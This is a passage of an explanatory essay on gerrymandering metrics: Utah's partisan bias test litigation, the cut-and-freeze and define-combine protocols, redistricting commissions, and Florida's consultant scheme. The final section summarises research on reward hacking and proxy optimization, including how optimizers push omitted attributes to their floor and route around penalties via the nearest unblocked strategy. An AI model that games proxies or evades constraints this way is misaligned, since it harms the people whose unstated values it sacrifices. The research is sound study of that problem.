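1. **Partisan bias.** In a tied statewide election, based on an average of recent statewide results, each party must win exactly two seats.
2. **Mean-median difference.** The score must be within two percentage points of zero.
3. **Ensemble analysis.** An expert generates at least 4,000 maps by computer and measures how far each map's districts are from the typical pattern of party support. The proposed map must be no further from it than 95% of them. The expert then removes every computer-drawn map that fails the partisan bias test and repeats the comparison with those that remain.

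Judges reviewing a map for partisan favoritism could consider only the results of these tests. Anyone alleging deliberate favoritism would also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than Proposition 4 had set.

Jowei Chen, whose simulations had helped to overturn Pennsylvania's map in 2018, testified for the voters and groups who had sued. He generated 10,000 maps of Utah that followed Proposition 4's neutral criteria, and 9,993 of them had a Democratic district. Only 11 of the 10,000 passed the partisan bias test, and six of those were Republican sweeps. Chen also applied the test to two sets of maps that the legislature's expert Sean Trende had used. One came from ALARM, a redistricting project whose founders include researchers at Harvard, and the other was Trende's own. Gibson gives the counts from which these percentages follow:

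| Source of the maps | Maps with a Democratic district that pass | Republican sweeps that pass | Sweeps among all maps | Sweeps among passing maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.05% | 86% | 0.07% | 55% |
| ALARM | 5% | 93% | 55% | 96% |
| Trende's main set | 11% | 86% | 40% | 84% |

The three sources give very different figures for how common sweeps are, but in all three the partisan bias test removes most maps with a Democratic district and keeps most sweeps. Chen called the test "effectively just a filter" for whether a plan has a Democratic district.

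Removing failed maps from the ensemble also changes what counts as typical. An ordinary ensemble can show that a sweep is unusual, but if the expert first removes nearly all the maps with a Democratic district, a sweep becomes the normal result. Michael Barber, another expert for the legislature, testified that he had removed maps from ensembles for breaking redistricting rules but never for failing a partisan test. Removing the failed maps from Chen's ensemble would have left only 11, far too few to estimate a 95% range.

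Map C passed the partisan bias test and had a mean-median difference of 1.45 points. All four of its districts leaned Republican. The least Republican district was 56.1% Republican, a higher share than in the least Republican district of 99.97% of Chen's maps. The plaintiffs' Map 1, which had a Democratic district in northern Salt Lake County, failed the partisan bias test and had a mean-median difference of 5.82 points.

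Some maps with a Democratic district could pass the test. The plaintiffs' Map 2, an adjusted version of Map C, passed with a district that was about 47% Republican, but the absolute value of its mean-median difference was 2.38 points, slightly over the second limit. A mapmaker could sometimes get both a Democratic seat and a perfect partisan bias score by aiming for them, but one who followed the neutral criteria would almost never get both by chance.

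Among Trende's maps, those with fewer county divisions and more compact districts were more likely to fail the test. A state that required a partisan bias score of zero would therefore have pushed mapmakers away from its own rules on county divisions and compactness.

The bill applied the partisan bias test only to congressional maps, although Trende had told lawmakers that the test was more useful for chambers with many districts. Gibson accepted evidence that the legislature's own district maps would have failed the test.

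### A baseline without Salt Lake County

Proposition 4 ranks keeping cities and counties whole just below equal population and compliance with federal law. Salt Lake County has about 1.19 million residents, and a congressional district has about 818,000. The county must therefore be in at least two districts, but nothing requires it to be in three or four.

Barber generated 50,000 maps for the legislature and wrote in his report that his program minimized county splits. On cross-examination he acknowledged that he had left Salt Lake County out of the program's definition of a county. The program therefore penalized splits of the other 28 counties but not of Salt Lake County. District lines have to run through some populated area, so they concentrated in Salt Lake County. About 64% of his maps split the county among four districts, 34% among three, and fewer than 2% between two.

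Barber acknowledged knowing that Salt Lake County is also the one Utah county with a large concentration of Democratic voters. Roughly half of his maps had a Democratic district, compared with more than 99.9% of Chen's. Barber's program used no election data to draw its lines. The partisan effect came from his choice to exempt Salt Lake County from a neutral rule.

Barber said the exemption was intentional. There is a case for treating the county differently, since no map can keep it whole, but a program can allow one division and still count any further ones. His set also contained only 14,668 different maps, and one map appeared 113 times in a row. Barber argued that repetition gave more weight to maps that met the criteria well. Some repetition is normal in the sampling method he used, but this much makes the effective sample far smaller than the total number of maps.

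Trende's program had ignored the boundaries of five counties, including Salt Lake. Maps in his main set most often had eight county divisions, while every map in Chen's had three. Nearly half of the maps in Trende's main set also contained a district in more than one piece. The more of these broken districts a map had, the more likely Republicans were to win all four districts. They did so in 34.5% of maps with no broken districts and 75% of maps in which all four were broken. Chen explained that when a program ignores county lines, it mixes voters from different places, so each district comes to resemble the state as a whole, which in Utah means a Republican district.

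Whether the legislature's Map C passed the legislature's own test depended on which maps it was compared with. Map C fell within the normal range of Trende's full sets, but outside the normal range when Chen kept only the maps with four or fewer county divisions. Gibson also found that Map C failed the third test of Senate Bill 1011 when compared with Chen's maps, because its districts were further from the typical pattern than those in 99.99% of them.

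Chen was a paid expert for one side, and his program is not public, though he gave it to the opposing experts. Barber objected that the program produced a northern Salt Lake County district suspiciously often. Chen answered that two cities at the county's southern end, Draper and Bluffdale, extend into Utah County. Keeping them whole tends to join the southern part of Salt Lake County to Utah County, which leaves the north to form its own district. Gibson accepted this explanation, and the order of priorities in Proposition 4 supports it.

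Earlier ensembles show how much the results depend on the rules and election data used. In 2019, DeFord and colleagues used a single, very Republican election and required only balanced populations, contiguity and compactness. About 94% of their maps were Republican sweeps. Adding a strict county rule and a broader set of elections made sweeps almost disappear. In the seven states that Tapp and colleagues studied, changing the encoded rules shifted a party's average by less than one seat. In Utah, the change from Chen's rules to Barber's shifted the average by only about half a seat, but Democrats had just one seat to lose.

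### The legislature's case for fixed tests

Utah's legislature defended its tests as a way to make a vague law usable. In the *Legislative Defendants' Brief in Support of 2025 Congressional Plan*, its lawyers said they had argued that the ban on unduly favoring a party was "difficult to implement" and raised questions of fairness that courts cannot decide. The judge had replied in August that the general wording left lawmakers some discretion over which standards and methods to apply. Senator Brady Brammer, who wrote the bill, said the bill used this discretion to provide "clarity for the courts".

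The demand for certainty reflects the concern that had persuaded the majority in *Rucho*, that judges would have to decide for themselves how much partisanship is too much. A fixed test gives every judge the same answer and lets mapmakers know in advance what they have to do. The demand had some basis, since North Carolina's legislators had met two suggested thresholds and still lost.

The lawyers also had an argument for this test. Proposition 4 mentions partisan symmetry by name, and Trende told lawmakers that partisan bias was the only real measure of it. The efficiency gap, by contrast, is erratic with only four seats, because one seat moves it by 25 points. Luz Escamilla, a Democratic senator on the redistricting committee, agreed "a hundred percent" that the efficiency gap did not suit a state with fewer than six districts. She and others had asked for more than one test, so Brammer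 added the mean-median difference and the ensemble.

These points make the bill seem less like a simple trick, but they do not show that its tests suited Utah. Gibson answered that Proposition 4 refers to "measures" in the plural and calls for the best available methods. She had never found the proposition's language unworkable, and the Ohio Supreme Court had applied similar language without a fixed formula. Lawmakers had discretion in how they carried out the ban on favoritism, but they could not use it to reverse the ban.

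The legislature's own experts helped her case. Barber had written that the two symmetry scores produce well-known paradoxes when the statewide vote is far from even, and had recommended considering several measures together and comparing them with a neutral ensemble. Jonathan Katz, who had defended symmetry against DeFord's criticism in 2023, told the court he would weigh many kinds of evidence rather than decide by a strict numerical cutoff. He had also acknowledged in a coauthored article that the promise of equal treatment at some future election "seems empty" to a minority party with no prospect of a majority.

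Gibson preferred to consider several measures, including the efficiency gap despite its instability. Christopher Warshaw, an expert for the plaintiffs, calculated an 11.7% gap in the Republicans' favor for Map C and a 2.4% gap in the Democrats' favor for Map 1. The choice of elections mattered here too. Warshaw included the 2022 US Senate race, counting the independent Evan McMullin as the Democrats' preferred candidate. When Barber left that race out, Map C's gap rose to 18.06%. Both figures for Map C favor the Republicans, so the direction of its gap is more certain than the size.

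### The tied election of 2026

Gibson ordered Utah to use Map 1 in 2026. One of her main reasons for rejecting the partisan bias test was that it assumes a tied election, which "simply does not occur in Utah". Democrats had not won a majority of the state's congressional vote in 35 years, and Republicans had usually won statewide races by more than 20 points.

A year later, it nearly occurred. Utah's congressional vote moved further left than any other state's, and the statewide totals were close, as Alberty (2026), in *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state*, reported. Ben McAdams, a Democrat, won the Salt Lake County district by about 45 points, and Republicans won the other three. Schott (2026), in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, applied the precinct results to the other maps:

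| Map | Democratic seats and winning margins | Republican seats and winning margins |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1, used in 2026 | One, by 44.7 points | Three, by 7.1, 13.9 and 20.8 points |
| Legislature's 2021 map | Two, by 2.8 and 3.0 points | Two, by 1.0 and 2.6 points |
| Map C | Two, by 16.6 and 17.3 points | Two, by 7.2 and 26.6 points |

The partisan bias test had predicted this result. Under that test, Map C and the 2021 map were unbiased because each party would win two seats in a tie, while Map 1 favored Republicans because they would win three. *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats* (Roth, 2026) likewise compared the maps precinct by precinct and found that the dispute may have spared Republicans a larger loss.

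Even the assumption of a uniform swing was fairly accurate. In earlier elections, the Republican share in the least Republican district had been about 43% on Map 1 and 56.1% on Map C. Judging by Schott's margins, both shares fell by roughly 14 or 15 points. These comparisons are limited because different maps would have attracted different candidates and campaigns.

The 2026 result weakens the claim that the test assumes an impossible election. It also makes "sign error", DeFord and colleagues' phrase for the paradox, seem too strong, since Map 1 did favor Republicans when the vote was close. But the partisan bias test doesn't measure how a map performs in the elections Utah usually has. In every past race used in the legislature's index, Map C would have given Democrats no seats, while Map 1 would normally have given them one. A map can treat the parties equally in a rare tie and still exclude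 the smaller one for decades. Proposition 4 bans undue favoritism without specifying the kind of election, but the legislature's test considered only a tie.

The legal dispute has continued, although two Republican members of Congress and other officials dropped a federal lawsuit against the new map (KSL, *Burgess Owens, Celeste Maloy dismiss their lawsuit over Utah's new congressional map*). In July, *McAdams win could give Utah lawmakers pause on reviving redistricting fight* (Higgins, 2026) described McAdams's primary victory as a new complication for any Republican attempt to ask voters to weaken the state's redistricting commission. The order against Senate Bill 1011 was preliminary. In November, the plaintiffs were also contesting a new system of three-judge panels for challenges to state laws, which they expected to affect later cases about Proposition 4 (Gehrke, 2026, *A new Supreme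 Court justice signed the petition to repeal Prop 4*). They asked Justice Michael Menssen to step aside because he had signed a petition to repeal Proposition 4, but on December 3 the state Supreme Court allowed him to stay on the case (Gehrke, 2026, *Justice will not be disqualified from case over signing petition*).

### The threshold, the votes and the test

Ohio's commission drew districts just past the threshold for counting as Democratic. A district that was 50.5% Democratic counted as much as one that was 70%, so the commission could raise the official number of Democratic seats without giving Democrats many safe ones. Anyone can see this from the margins, and a smoother measure would remove most of the gain. If each of the third plan's 19 closest Democratic-leaning districts had counted as half a seat, the plan would have had 35.5 Democratic House seats instead of 45, which is closer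 to the 32 that Democrats won.

In North Carolina the dispute was over which election data to use. Replacing one set of elections with another can move a map's score across the limit without changing any of its lines, so the switch can't be detected by looking at the map. Naming the elections before anyone draws the lines would prevent such a switch, although whoever names them could still favor one side.

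Senate Bill 1011 specified which elections to average, but it left more room for manipulation by letting the legislature choose the test. A mapmaker who controls the test can choose one that classifies ordinary maps as unfair and the preferred kind as fair, and doesn't need to find an unusual map that passes. Lawmakers can check for this by running a proposed test on neutral maps before adopting it. A test that rejects 9,989 of 10,000 maps drawn under the state's own criteria measures something other than compliance with those criteria.

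That check depends on the quality of the neutral maps. Against Barber's baseline, in which about half the maps were sweeps before anyone applied a partisan test, Map C would have looked much less unusual. His choice was a single exception in a computer program, and it came to light because the plaintiffs' expert could examine the program and their lawyers could question its author under oath.

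## Changing who draws the map instead of adding metrics

In Ohio, North Carolina and Utah, the politicians who drew the maps also influenced the metrics used to evaluate them. Some reformers would therefore leave the metrics unchanged and change who draws the lines, or restrict what mapmakers may know and intend.

### One party cuts and the other freezes

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*, adapt this idea to redistricting. Their protocol, "I cut, you freeze", needs no neutral mapmaker:

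1. The first party divides the whole state into the required number of districts.
2. The second party chooses one of those districts and freezes it, which makes it final.
3. The second party redraws the rest of the state and hands the new map back.
4. The first party freezes one of the new districts and redraws what remains. The parties continue in turn until every district is final.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent decides which of its drawings survive.

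In the 50-voter state, A has 30 voters and B has 20. Suppose that a mapmaker can group any ten voters into a district, wherever they live. A goes first and puts six of its voters in every district, which would win it all five seats if the map stood. B freezes one district, giving A one seat. B then redraws the other four, putting eight of its 16 remaining voters in each of two districts and none in the others. A freezes a district with no B voters and wins a second seat, but that district uses ten of A's voters, so B leads 16 to 14 in the rest of the state. A now puts seven voters in each of two districts and fills the third with B's voters, and B freezes the third. Finally, B puts its last six voters in one district and A freezes the other, so A ends with three seats and B with two.

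A wins three seats and B wins two. A could have won all five by drawing the map alone, and B could have won three the same way. The formula that Pegden and his coauthors derive for perfect play also gives A three seats if A cuts first.

With a large number of districts, a party with a share α of the voters wins this share of the seats:

2α² if α is at most 1/2, and 1 − 2(1 − α)² if α is larger

Under the protocol, a party with 60% of the vote gets 68% of the seats, and one with 40% gets 32%. If a party with 40% drew the map alone and could ignore geography, it could win 80% of the seats. At 60% of the vote, the protocol's efficiency gap is only −2%, although nobody has to calculate it. For any number of districts, a party needs a majority of voters to win a majority of seats, apart from rounding.

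Pegden and colleagues also prove that, in a state with *n* districts, either party can choose any group as large as one district's population and ensure that no district contains more than 2/√n of it, even if districts must be connected. With 36 districts, that is a third. A party therefore cannot pack a community into one district if the other party is determined to prevent it. In a simpler protocol, where each party freezes a district that it drew itself, both parties can win roughly proportional numbers of seats but can also pack whomever they like. However, a party could use the power to break up groups against a minority community that needs its own district to elect anyone.

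The seat formula assumes that the parties know how everyone will vote, that a bare majority makes a district safe, and that voters can be grouped freely. Pegden and colleagues expect the rough balance between the parties to hold in practice, but not the exact numbers. The protocol can also fail because of geography. If party A leads in every neighborhood, it wins every district whatever party B does. Pegden and colleagues write that such a consistent pattern does not occur in the United States, but Massachusetts comes close.

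### One party defines and the other combines

*A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* (Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca, 2023) proposes a procedure with only two steps. For a state with N districts, one party, the definer, draws 2N connected subdistricts of equal population. The other party, the combiner, then joins neighboring pairs to make the final N districts. The definer has to anticipate the pairing that would hurt it most, so its best subdistricts may look quite different from a gerrymander it would draw alone.

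Their simplest example is a version of Iowa with 30 precincts, five districts and an evenly split vote. Either party could win four seats by drawing the map alone. Under the define-combine procedure, the defining party wins three, whichever party that is.

Palmer and his coauthors then simulated the procedure in every state with at least two congressional districts, using votes from the 2020 presidential election. They used a short-burst search, like the one Ratliff and her colleagues ran against fairness scores. To score each set of subdistricts under define-combine, they ran a second search for the opponent's best pairing.

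| Who draws the map in every state | Democratic seats out of 429 |
|---|---|
| Democrats alone | 334 |
| Republicans alone | 137 |
| Democrats define, Republicans combine | 249 |
| Republicans define, Democrats combine | 211 |

Sole control of every map was worth 197 seats. Under define-combine, the choice of who went first was worth 46, adding up the difference in each state. (The national totals differ by less because some states give the advantage to the combiner.)

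The procedure can also accommodate districts for minority voters. In ten trials for Georgia, the researchers fixed four majority-Black districts before dividing the rest of the state into ten. Sole control of those ten districts changed the result by three to six seats. With define-combine, the order of play changed the result by one seat in three trials and had no effect in the other seven.

These simulations counted a bare majority as a win and imposed fewer legal requirements than real mapmakers face. A search can also miss a party's best strategy, though the procedure performed well on small grids where the researchers could check every map. The simulated maps came closer to proportionality than the maps drawn by legislatures and adopted after the 2020 census. They did about as well as those adopted from independent commissions and courts, or slightly worse. Palmer said in BU Today's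 *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians’ Gerrymandering?* that the procedure "could draw some really ugly-looking districts". A state could also require compactness, but that would limit both parties' moves.

Both protocols rely on the parties being rivals. If party leaders would rather protect incumbents on both sides, they can use their turns to do that, and no neutral participant is there to object. A majority party also has little reason to give up sole control of the map. Palmer and colleagues suggest that state courts could order define-combine when they need a replacement map. Judges would then not have to choose a measure of partisan bias, a task the majority in *Rucho* thought impossible.

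### What independent commissions have achieved

Commissions have a longer record, and they drew the congressional districts in ten states after the 2020 census. *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do*, published in Good Authority by Christopher Warshaw, Eric McGhee and Michal Migurski, compares commission plans with those drawn by others. Warshaw later testified for the plaintiffs in Utah. Congressional and state legislative plans drawn by either party had an efficiency gap of about 10% in that party's favor, while plans from commissions, courts and divided governments averaged close to zero. Commissions also drew competitive congressional districts about ten percentage points more often than partisan legislatures did, but the difference for state legislative districts was only about 2.5 points.

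This comparison does not show that commissions caused the difference, because states do not adopt them at random. Politicians rarely give up control voluntarily, so commissions are more likely where voters can put a measure on the ballot. Those states might have had fairer maps even without commissions.

McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues (2024), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, tried to separate the two explanations. They measured how far each state's congressional map was from an ensemble of neutral maps after the 2010 and 2020 censuses, then compared the change in states that had reformed their procedures with the change in similar states that had not. Subtracting the neutral baseline accounted for shifts in where each party's voters lived.

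They also scored each procedure by how much freedom it gave a party that controlled every partisan office. To compute the score, they modeled redistricting as a game with moves for drawing the map, vetoing it, resolving a deadlock and going to court. A reform like Michigan's, which replaced full legislative control with an independent commission, brought a state's map about 0.8 seats closer to the neutral baseline, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.3. The estimated share of competitive seats rose from 25% to 32%, but the effect on competition is uncertain because the range around the 32% was 20% to 45%. These estimates assume that, without reform, the reforming states would have followed the same trend as the others, but voters angry enough to create a commission may already have been changing their state's politics in other ways.

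The details of a commission matter a great deal. McCartan and colleagues estimated what would happen if every state copied one of three designs:

| Design | Main features | Extra Democratic seats nationwide | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Nonpartisan commission, no partisan veto, possible court review | 22 | 7 to 38 |
| Ohio | Legislature draws first, with vetoes and a backup commission | 8 | 1 to 15 |
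| New York | Nonpartisan commission, followed by several partisan vetoes | 6 | 0 to 12 |

Democrats gain under all three because the existing maps, taken together, favored Republicans, partly through gerrymandering and partly through geography.

When a legislature takes over after a deadlock or can reject a commission's work, the majority party has little reason to compromise. New York's commission failed to agree on a plan after the 2020 census, so the Democratic legislature passed its own map, which the state's highest court struck down. Commissions in four other states were advisory, and only Maine's legislature adopted the proposed congressional map, according to CNN's *A fair maps success story or multi-layered stages of Dante’s hell*. The Brennan Center's *Who Controlled Redistricting in Every State* reports that Utah's legislature ignored proposals that could have created a Democratic-leaning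 district in Salt Lake City.

### Rules about information and purpose

California's commissioners may not use partisan data when they draw district lines. Such a ban makes precise packing and cracking harder, but anyone who knows a state well knows roughly where its Democrats live. Rodden and Weighill warn that even seemingly neutral criteria, such as the rule for deciding which areas count as adjacent across water, can have large, unforeseen partisan effects. Barber's exemption for Salt Lake County had such an effect in Utah. A mapmaker who obeys a data ban cannot check for these effects, so somebody else would have to test the finished map.

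A rule about purpose addresses what the mapmaker is trying to do, and one example is Douglas's proposed presumption against a second map in the same decade. In Washington Monthly's *Mid-Decade redistricting raises troubling issues for state courts* (2025), he wrote that neutral reasons could overcome it, such as a natural disaster that moved many people or a new independent commission's wish to replace a legislature's gerrymander. Douglas bases the presumption partly on state constitutions that declare the people sovereign or tie redistricting to the census. He also argues that a map drawn from old census figures has unequal districts from the start.

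The presumption would stop some gerrymanders without limiting how biased any map can be. A legislature could still draw an extreme map right after the census, and a later majority would find that map harder to replace. The legislature could also invent a neutral reason, and a judge would have to decide whether to believe it.

Courts also have to be willing to adopt the rule. Missouri's constitution requires lawmakers to draw congressional districts after each census, and in 2025 the Republican legislature drew a second map that divided the Kansas City area. Before the Missouri Supreme Court (2026), the challengers conceded that the constitution did not expressly forbid this but argued that it did so "by clear implication". The map's defenders replied that nothing in the text prohibited it. A commentary from WRVO (2025) compared this argument to the film *Air Bud*, in which a dog plays basketball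 because no rule forbids it. The court sided with the legislature in March 2026. The law professor Allen Rostron told Axios that lawmakers could in theory now redraw the districts "over and over" (*Missouri court allows mid-decade redistricting*, 2026).

### Florida's consultants and the public hearings

Florida has the most detailed record of a purpose rule in use. Its 2010 Fair Districts Amendment bans drawing maps to favor a party or an incumbent. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *League of Women Voters of Florida v. Detzner*, Justice Barbara Pariente (2015) explained that the ban covers "intent, not effect". A map that happens to help one party is lawful, but even slight deliberate favoritism is prohibited. Challengers therefore have to find out what the mapmakers were trying to do.

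In December 2010, a month after voters approved the amendment, Republican consultants met legislative staff at the state party's headquarters. Witnesses later recalled that the consultants were told they would have no "seat at the table" but could take part like any other citizen. The consultants wrote scripts for speakers at public hearings and recruited people to submit, under their own names, maps that the consultants had drawn. An aide to the House speaker sent one consultant at least 24 draft congressional maps, mostly before the public saw them, using a personal e-mail account, a file-sharing service and a thumb drive.

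The Legislature had held 26 public hearings, and the Supreme Court had earlier praised its openness. Three staff members did most of the drawing, and the trial judge believed their testimony that they had known nothing of the scheme. Their superiors had made real efforts to shield them from partisan influence. But the judge concluded that the consultants had found other ways to influence the map. Banning partisan data from the staff's computers would not have prevented this, because the consultants' proposals arrived as suggestions from ordinary citizens.

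One consultant's notes asked whether the draft maps should "start less compliant and evolve through the process". A mapmaker who starts with a bad enough map can always show steady improvement. The Legislature later argued in court that each draft was more compact than the last and split fewer cities and counties, and that this ruled out partisan intent. The judge pointed out that this pattern matched the strategy in the notes.

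Legislators and consultants had deleted almost all their e-mails about redistricting, so the case depended on documents that the challengers obtained from the consultants after a long legal fight. In July 2015, the Florida Supreme Court upheld the finding of partisan intent and ruled that the Legislature now had to justify its lines. It ordered the Legislature to redraw eight districts and any others affected by the changes. Lawmakers ended a special session that August without passing a map, according to an order in *League of Women Voters of Florida v. Detzner* (2015). In December, the court chose a map the challengers had proposed, WUFT (2015) reported.

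The ban eventually worked, but by then Florida had held two congressional elections after the Legislature passed the original map. It also worked only because some of the evidence survived, and future mapmakers who read the opinion have good reason to write less down.

### California's voters set aside their commission's map

California's commission was bypassed without being infiltrated. In 2025, after Texas redrew its districts to give Republicans five more seats, California's Democratic legislature passed a congressional map meant to give Democrats five more. Voters approved it that November as Proposition 50, according to PBS NewsHour's *Live Results* (2025). The measure sets aside the commission's congressional map until after the 2030 census, according to CalMatters.

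The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which submitted the new map, defended it on traditional grounds, arguing that it kept districts more compact and split 57 cities, compared with 60 under the commission's map (KTVU's *Election Results* (2025)). Both claims could be true of a map drawn openly for partisan gain. In November 2026, five Republican incumbents lost and the party kept only four of the state's 52 seats (Miller's *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation* (2026)). The national swing toward Democrats probably contributed to these losses.

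Democrats won at least 39 more House seats than they needed for a majority, so they would have controlled the chamber without the five from California. Two days after the election, LAist's *Democrats’ blue wave beat Texas’ GOP gerrymanders* (2026) discussed whether Proposition 50 had been necessary. Californians could not have known the margin when they voted a year earlier, and they also had a serious argument for setting aside the commission's map. A commission can make one state's delegation fair, but control of the House depends on every state, so if only one party's states refrain from gerrymandering, the House as a whole may become less fair.

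Douglas's proposal has the same problem. If California's courts struck down their state's new map while Texas's courts upheld theirs, the rule would restrain only one side. Douglas suggested that California's judges follow the Texas ruling, but admitted that this was "a bad solution", since each court should interpret its own constitution. He would prefer courts in every state to adopt the presumption independently.

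## What theory says about objectives that leave something out

Commissions and rules about purpose are ways to handle a list of metrics that leaves something out. Economists and AI researchers have studied such omissions with mathematical models. In a model, they can write down the whole intent, leave part of it out of the optimizer's instructions, and calculate how much harm the omission causes.

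### Optimizing part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that acts on her behalf. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The person cannot list everything she values, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as far as the resources allow.

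They prove that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged. This happens even if the proxy doesn't reward reducing the missing attribute itself.

Reaching the floor is not always a disaster. A second theorem gives two conditions under which it is:

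1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set.
2. At least one missing attribute has a low enough floor.

If the first condition holds, then for any value *u*, however bad, there is a floor low enough that full optimization leaves the person with *u* or less. This is true whatever route the robot takes and whichever attributes she put in the proxy, as long as she left one out.

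Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If sensitivity falls toward zero as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total value rises for a while and then falls below where it started, and the same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

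### Four attributes and a budget of 12

A small example shows the size of the effect. Four attributes share 12 units of a resource, each has a floor of 0.01, and the true value is the sum of their natural logarithms:

Value = ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c* + ln *d*

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since going from 1 to 2 units adds as much as going from 2 to 4. The best division is three units each. If the proxy leaves out *d*, the optimizer cuts *d* to its minimum and gives each of the others almost four units. The proxy score rises from 3.30 to 4.16, while the true value falls from 4.39 to −0.45.

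| What the optimizer maximizes | *a*, *b* and *c*, each | *d* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four attributes | 3 | 3 | 4.39 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* only | 4.00 | 0.01 | −0.45 |
| *a*, *b* and *c*, with *d* at least 1 | 3.67 | 1 | 3.90 |
| *a*, *b* and *c*, with *d* at least 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.39 |
| *a*, *b* and *c*, with *d* at least 6 | 2 | 6 | 3.87 |

Both of the theorem's conditions matter here. With a floor of 0.5 instead of 0.01, leaving out *d* would still give a value of 3.34. And if the true value were the plain sum of the four attributes, it would be 12 however the optimizer divided the resource, so leaving out *d* would not lower it.

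Requiring *d* to be at least 1 recovers most of the loss. The optimizer stops at exactly 1, because any more would lower its score. Economists call such a constraint *binding*, meaning that the optimizer would score higher if the constraint were looser. The constraint does not protect *d* above 1. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a similar response to penalties. If designers penalize an optimizer's highest-scoring option, the optimizer may switch to the most similar option that escapes the penalty.

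A binding constraint on an attribute has the same effect as giving that attribute some weight in a sum. Raising the threshold slightly above 1 would lower the proxy by 3/11 of a point per extra unit of *d*. Dropping the constraint and adding 3/11 × ln *d* to the proxy would produce the same division. A threshold of 1 therefore gives *d* about a quarter of the weight of each other attribute. A threshold of 3 gives *d* the correct weight of 1, and a threshold of 6 gives it a weight of 3, which does slightly more harm than a threshold of 1.

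The constraint and the weight stop being equivalent when the budget changes. If it doubles to 24, the constraint keeps *d* at 1, for a true value of 6.11, while the weighted sum lets *d* rise to 2, for a true value of 6.67. If the budget instead falls to 6, the constraint still keeps *d* at 1, for a true value of 1.53, while the weighted sum lets *d* fall to 0.5, for a true value of 1.13. A constraint therefore protects an attribute better when resources are short. But when an optimizer becomes more capable, none of the gain goes to an attribute that only a constraint protects.

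### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The robot could leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, or the person could revise the proxy as the world changes. In theory, the two together lead to the best possible state even if the proxy never covers more than two attributes at a time.

Suppose the four attributes start at 6, 3, 2 and 1, for a value of 3.58. The person picks the least sensitive attribute, *a*, and the most sensitive, *d*, and asks the robot to improve only those two. The robot sets both to 3.5, which raises the value to 4.30. She then pairs one of those two attributes with *c*. The robot sets both to 2.75, and the value reaches 4.37, already close to the maximum.

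The person must know the current level of every attribute to choose the next pair, and the robot must be able to keep the attributes outside that pair constant. This remedy therefore suits attributes that the person can observe but would struggle to combine in one formula, and it doesn't help with an attribute that nobody is observing.

### When one reward can replace another

In the budget example, the optimizer maximized the proxy. Real training usually stops short of the maximum, so a proxy that is safe to increase by any amount would be reassuring. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and *unhackable* if no change does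 both.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers are the values of the three rooms in that order:

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The one missing room never outweighs a room that counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
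| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score more than the kitchen alone |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | No | The kitchen is worth more than both other rooms |

The last row follows from the same test, though it is not one of their cases. A proxy that includes every room can still be hackable if its weights are wrong. One that ignores two rooms can be unhackable but is still incomplete. A robot that gets points only for the kitchen may never clean the attic, although no increase in its score can make the house worse.

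This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. In the first row, the proxy ignores the kitchen. One policy cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and never cleans the kitchen, so its expected score is 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleans the kitchen. Its expected proxy score is lower, at 0.5, but its expected true reward is 1.5.

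Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function is like a flat slope with straight, parallel contour lines. If two slopes face in different directions, some small step always goes up one and down the other. The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, because small steps in every direction are still available.

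A finite set of policies has gaps, so the harmful step may not lead to another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This covers all deterministic policies in the finite environments they study, but it doesn't guarantee that the proxy is useful or easy to measure. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the negative result is closer to their case.

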